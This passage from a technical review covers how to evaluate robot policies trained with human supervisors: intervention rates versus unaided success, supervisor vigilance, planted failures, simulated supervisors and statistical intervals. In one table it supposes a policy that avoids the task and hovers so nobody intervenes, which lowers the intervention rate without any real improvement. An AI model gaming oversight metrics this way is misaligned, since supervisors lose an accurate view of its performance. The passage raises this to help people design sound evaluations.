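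Other theories may make the mentor's job easier. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), mentors only need to know one safe action, rather than recognise every dangerous one. A tired person can probably still choose to stop the car, even when they can no longer judge whether it is safe to overtake. There can be several mentors, and the share of time they spend intervening approaches zero.

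## Testing the policy and the assumptions behind its guarantee

If a supervisor tires halfway through training, a proof that assumes supervisors don't tire no longer applies, even though the training log may look normal. A trainer therefore has to test both the policy and the proof's assumptions about its supervisors.

### Counting only unaided success

Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot completes all of it alone, whereas some earlier work also counted episodes in which a person had helped. The intervention rate cannot replace this measure because it can fall for several reasons.

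Suppose a supervisor steps in during 40 per cent of episodes, always when the robot is about to fail, and rescues the attempt every time. A few rounds later, the supervisor steps in during only 20 per cent. Any of these changes could be the cause:

| | Episodes with an intervention | Success with help | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| The policy fails half as often | 20% | 100% | 80% |
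| A tired supervisor misses half the failures | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| The policy avoids the task in half of episodes | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In the last row, the robot hovers harmlessly in half of its episodes, so nobody stops it, and behaves as before in the rest. The improvement in the second row does not appear in success with help, which was already at 100 per cent. A falling intervention rate is a warning sign if unaided success stays flat or drops.

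*ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system for supervising several robots, assumes that a policy should need less human help as it improves. The system's human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 points for an older system called Sirius. But ARMADA started with more interventions than Sirius, so its rate had more room to fall. The rate is a fair measure of human labour, which limits how many robots one person can supervise, but it doesn't measure how well the robots would do alone.

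California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every time a car left autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine takeovers. The department dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new measures, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a system failure, so someone has to record why the driver took over.

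Unaided success is also hard to measure during training, because a supervisor may interrupt attempts that would have worked. In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the good robot's successes. At that rate, a policy that would succeed in 90 per cent of episodes scores only 81 per cent. Training also adds random noise to the robot's actions so that it explores. A separate test avoids both problems. Pronovost and colleagues turn off this noise and test each policy without the supervisor to measure success, then with the supervisor to measure the intervention rate. On a real robot, someone must still be ready to press the emergency stop, and every stop should count as a failure.

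### Checking the supervisor with planted failures

As a policy improves, its supervisor has less to do and can become worse at supervising. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and had to judge its actions after waits of 8 to 92 seconds. Their responses slowed as the wait grew, by about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. Responses did not slow over the session, but people blinked more often and for longer, which suggests they were becoming less alert. The analysis left out the trials with no response, about a tenth of the total, so we can't tell from it whether long waits also led to more misses.

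Other research suggests that rare failures are easier to miss. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* cites driving studies in which people missed rare hazards more often than common ones. The shape-sorting study found the reverse, with fewer misses for the better robot. But even that robot failed in a quarter of its trials, so the study may not predict how people supervise a robot that fails once in a hundred.

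A trainer can check how often the supervisor catches failures by planting some, such as a scripted episode in which the arm drifts away from the hole. Suppose the supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted failures early in training and 12 of 20 later, while the share of ordinary episodes with an intervention falls from 18 to 6 per cent. If every intervention was needed, the policy's failure rate fell from $0.18/0.9=20$ per cent to $0.06/0.6=10$ per cent. The failure rate therefore halved, while the intervention rate fell by two-thirds.

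Planted failures may also keep people alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies this remedy for visual search, where misses have mostly proved difficult to reduce by other means. The planted episodes must be safe and should stay out of the training data.

### Choosing a simulated supervisor

Few teams have the resources to have people supervise every method they want to compare, so most comparisons use a program as the supervisor. Which method performs best can depend on the program chosen.

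Teegavarapu and colleagues built theirs from the takeovers of their eight participants, who tended to step in when progress stalled. Their progress-aware model uses the same measure of progress as their analysis of those takeovers, the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

The simulated supervisor intervenes with probability $\alpha$ when $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and with a lower probability $\beta$ otherwise. The researchers tried window lengths $k$ from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds $\delta$ from −0.5 to 0.5. The pair that best predicted real interventions across all people and tasks was $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$, with $\alpha=0.599$ and $\beta=0.377$.

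The fitted model responds more to setbacks than to stalls because its threshold is negative, and a robot that stands still doesn't reach it. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot 20 steps from success has a value of 0.82. To reach the threshold, its value has to fall below 0.66 within nine steps, which corresponds to being 41 steps from success.

The value of $\beta$ is also puzzling. If it applies at every step, the simulated supervisor intervenes within about three steps on average, even when the robot is doing well. In the held-out test data, people intervened at only about 8 per cent of steps. Anyone who reuses the model should compare its overall intervention rate with that of real people.

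The researchers compared it with a model that reacts to bad actions and one that intervenes at random at the human rate. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that were real, and *recall* is the share of real interventions that the model predicted. The last two columns follow from these figures if people intervene at 84 of every 1,000 steps:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Predicted per 1,000 steps | Correct |
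|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-aware | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Bad actions | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress-aware model is the best of the three, despite its many false alarms. The paper describes both the tuning data and the test data as held out. If they were the same recordings, the comparison is biased in favor of the progress-aware model.

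For choosing a learning method, it matters more whether a simulated supervisor ranks the methods as people do. The researchers took the six methods from their study with four human supervisors and ranked them by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

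$n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. The progress-aware model ranked all six methods in the same order as people did, so $\rho$ was 1.0. The other two models matched the human ranking less closely. HIL-SERL did better with random interventions and worse with the model that reacts to bad actions. That model favoured HG-DAgger, so a researcher who used it alone could overestimate how well HG-DAgger works with real supervisors.

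A random ordering of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking, so the agreement is probably not pure luck. But the human ranking is based on only eight training runs per method. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so which of them came last could easily be due to chance. If two neighbouring methods swapped places, $\rho$ would fall to 0.94. The test also covers only two simulated tasks, and two of the six methods are versions of Q-OIL.

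Until someone repeats this with more people and tasks, a trainer should compare methods under at least two different simulated supervisors. If the best method depends on the supervisor, only a trial with real people can determine which is better.

### Late stops, false alarms and misses

Once a method does well with a competent simulated supervisor, the next test is to make that supervisor worse and see when the learner fails. Pronovost and colleagues did this for RLIF and RIFT. Their program stopped a simulated lunar lander a fixed number of steps late, stopped it for no reason, or failed to stop it when it should have. The table gives the share of landings that succeeded without the supervisor:

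| Supervisor's error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Stops 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| False alarms in 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False alarms in 98% of episodes | 43% | 78% |
| False alarms in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |

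Most of RLIF's figures are uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, so its rises and falls under noise are weak evidence of a real effect. However, its performance clearly collapses when stops come 32 or more steps late. RIFT tolerates every delay in the table.

Misses do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99 per cent of the steps that call for a stop, the average penalty at such a step falls from 1 to 0.01, which is still ten times the 0.001 weight on staying close to the base policy in these experiments.

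False alarms do more harm because each one ends the episode, so the learner gets no data from the steps that would have followed. The percentages in the table are for an episode as long as a typical successful one. If that is 200 steps, a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent per step affects 80 per cent of episodes, and a rate of 2.3 per cent affects 99 per cent. When 99 per cent of episodes are affected, RIFT does no better than RLIF.

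False alarms also violate the assumption in RIFT's main theorem that some policy avoids all interventions, because no policy can avoid stops that come at random. With false alarms in four episodes out of five, RIFT still landed in 92 per cent of attempts, so a policy can perform well even when the assumption fails.

The simulated errors are milder than they look, however. The program decides separately at each step whether to miss a problem. If the lander descends too fast for 50 steps and the program has a 90 per cent chance of missing each one, it still has a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping the lander at least once, whereas a person looking at a phone would miss all 50. The simulated delays are also mild. If the episode ends before a late stop is due, the program records the stop on the last step, but a person who is too late may never press the button.

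A team that repeats these tests should use the errors it measured in its own supervisors. The simulated supervisor should miss whole failures rather than single steps, and its delay should vary. One version should always miss the same kind of failure, such as a jam that the camera can't show. The learner then never gets a penalty for that failure, rather than just a weaker one.

The team can then raise each error rate until unaided success drops. If success drops only well above the measured rate, the method has a margin of safety. If it drops below the measured rate, the team needs better supervisors or a different method. People in the shape-sorting study interrupted 2 to 10 per cent of good attempts. RIFT still landed 99 per cent of the time with false alarms in 20 per cent of episodes, so random false alarms at the human rate would probably not matter in the landing task.

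### Putting an interval around the success rate

Many comparisons of trained policies rely on too few trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate. No two define success the same way.

A confidence interval shows how much a success rate could owe to luck. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. If $\hat p$ is the share of successes in $n$ trials, its ends are

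$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 72 to 100 per cent. So when Zhao and colleagues plot success over the last ten episodes of training, even a perfect score leaves room for a policy that fails one time in four.

Zhao and colleagues tested their final policies in 15 trials per task. For pushing a T-shaped block into place, the results were:

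| Method | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42–85% |
| HG-DAgger | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| ConRFT | 7 of 15 | 47% | 25–70% |
| HIL-SERL | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |

SiLRI has the highest rate, but these trials don't show that it outperforms HG-DAgger. Its rate is 13 points higher, and the interval for that difference runs from about 20 points in HG-DAgger's favour to 43 in SiLRI's.

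Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. The intervals for SiLRI and HIL-SERL overlap, but the difference between the two methods is probably 4 to 64 points. For hanging the decorative knot, 15 trials per method were plenty to show a difference between SiLRI, which succeeded every time (interval 80 to 100 per cent), and HG-DAgger, which succeeded eight times (30 to 75 per cent).

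Small differences in success rate take far more trials to detect. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent requires about 356 trials per policy. At a minute per trial, testing two policies would take about 12 hours.

A *sequential test* can shorten this by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test has to be designed for repeated checking, because checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first good result produces too many false discoveries. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential method that needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. The method also accepts partial credit, which separated policies faster than success or failure alone. For the peg, a trial could earn one point for picking it up, two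 for reaching the hole and three for inserting it. The success rate should still appear beside the score, since a robot that always reaches the hole but never inserts the peg would average two points out of three.

### Reporting results by operator

The intervals above describe one trained policy. They don't show what would happen if the team trained it again with another supervisor.

Suppose three operators each train a policy, and the policies succeed in 45, 40 and 20 of 50 test trials each, or 70 per cent overall. All 50 trials of a policy share the same operator and training run, so the Wilson interval for 150 independent trials, 62 to 77 per cent, is too narrow. Treating each operator as a single observation, with rates of 90, 80 and 40 per cent, gives a standard interval for the average that runs from 4 per cent to beyond 100. Results from three operators therefore provide almost no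 information about how a fourth operator's policy would perform, and 500 more trials of the same three policies wouldn't help.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes a similar point about factory robots that do one job after another without a reset. Each job depends on the state earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends treating whole runs as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence within each run. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections are unreliable when there are few runs.

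With only a few operators, the report should give each one's result, so that readers can see a large gap, such as one between 90 and 40 per cent. The gap could come from the operators or from luck in training. Separating these causes requires repeated runs with the same operator. When each operator supervises several methods, the order should vary between operators so that practice doesn't favour whichever method comes last.

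### A checklist of assumptions

A policy that passes its tests may still meet situations the tests left out. A team that wants to rely on a proof for those situations has to check the proof's assumptions about the supervisor. Most of these checks need only a few scripted or recorded episodes.

One assumption is that supervisors would not interrupt their own behaviour. To test this, the trainer can record them doing the task and later replay the recordings as if the robot were acting alone. Supervisors may recognise their own style, so it helps to mix in recordings of other people. If a supervisor stops even a few of their own attempts, the assumption is false for that person.

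If the supervisors stop none of the replays, the assumption may still be false. After 20 replays without a stop, the true rate of stops could be as high as 17 per cent, by the calculation Gao and colleagues use for 20 successes in 20 trials. When a proof assumes that the rate is exactly zero, this check can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it.

| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | Result that would refute it |
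|---|---|---|
| The supervisor stays the same throughout | DAgger's bound, and those for asking a mentor | The supervisor catches fewer planted failures, or corrects the same stuck positions differently, at the end of training than at the start |
| Timing depends only on the present state | The theorems for RLIF and RIFT | People step in more often when the robot has been stuck in a position for five seconds than when it has just arrived there |
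| An intervention-free policy exists | RIFT's theorem about which policy the learner chooses, and AGSA's guarantee for the final policy | People sometimes interrupt every behaviour the trainer shows them, including flawless attempts and a robot that holds still |
| The supervisor's own behaviour would never be interrupted | RLIF's bound | The supervisor stops a replay of their own attempt |
| Every serious mistake triggers a takeover | The bound for human gating | A planted failure passes without a takeover |
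| The intended action is the most common one in every state | The bounds for random slips | In repeated corrections from one stuck position, a wrong action is the most common |
| The learner can reproduce the supervisor's actions | The bound for cloning a consistent supervisor | The learner keeps disagreeing with the supervisor in new episodes, however much data it gets |
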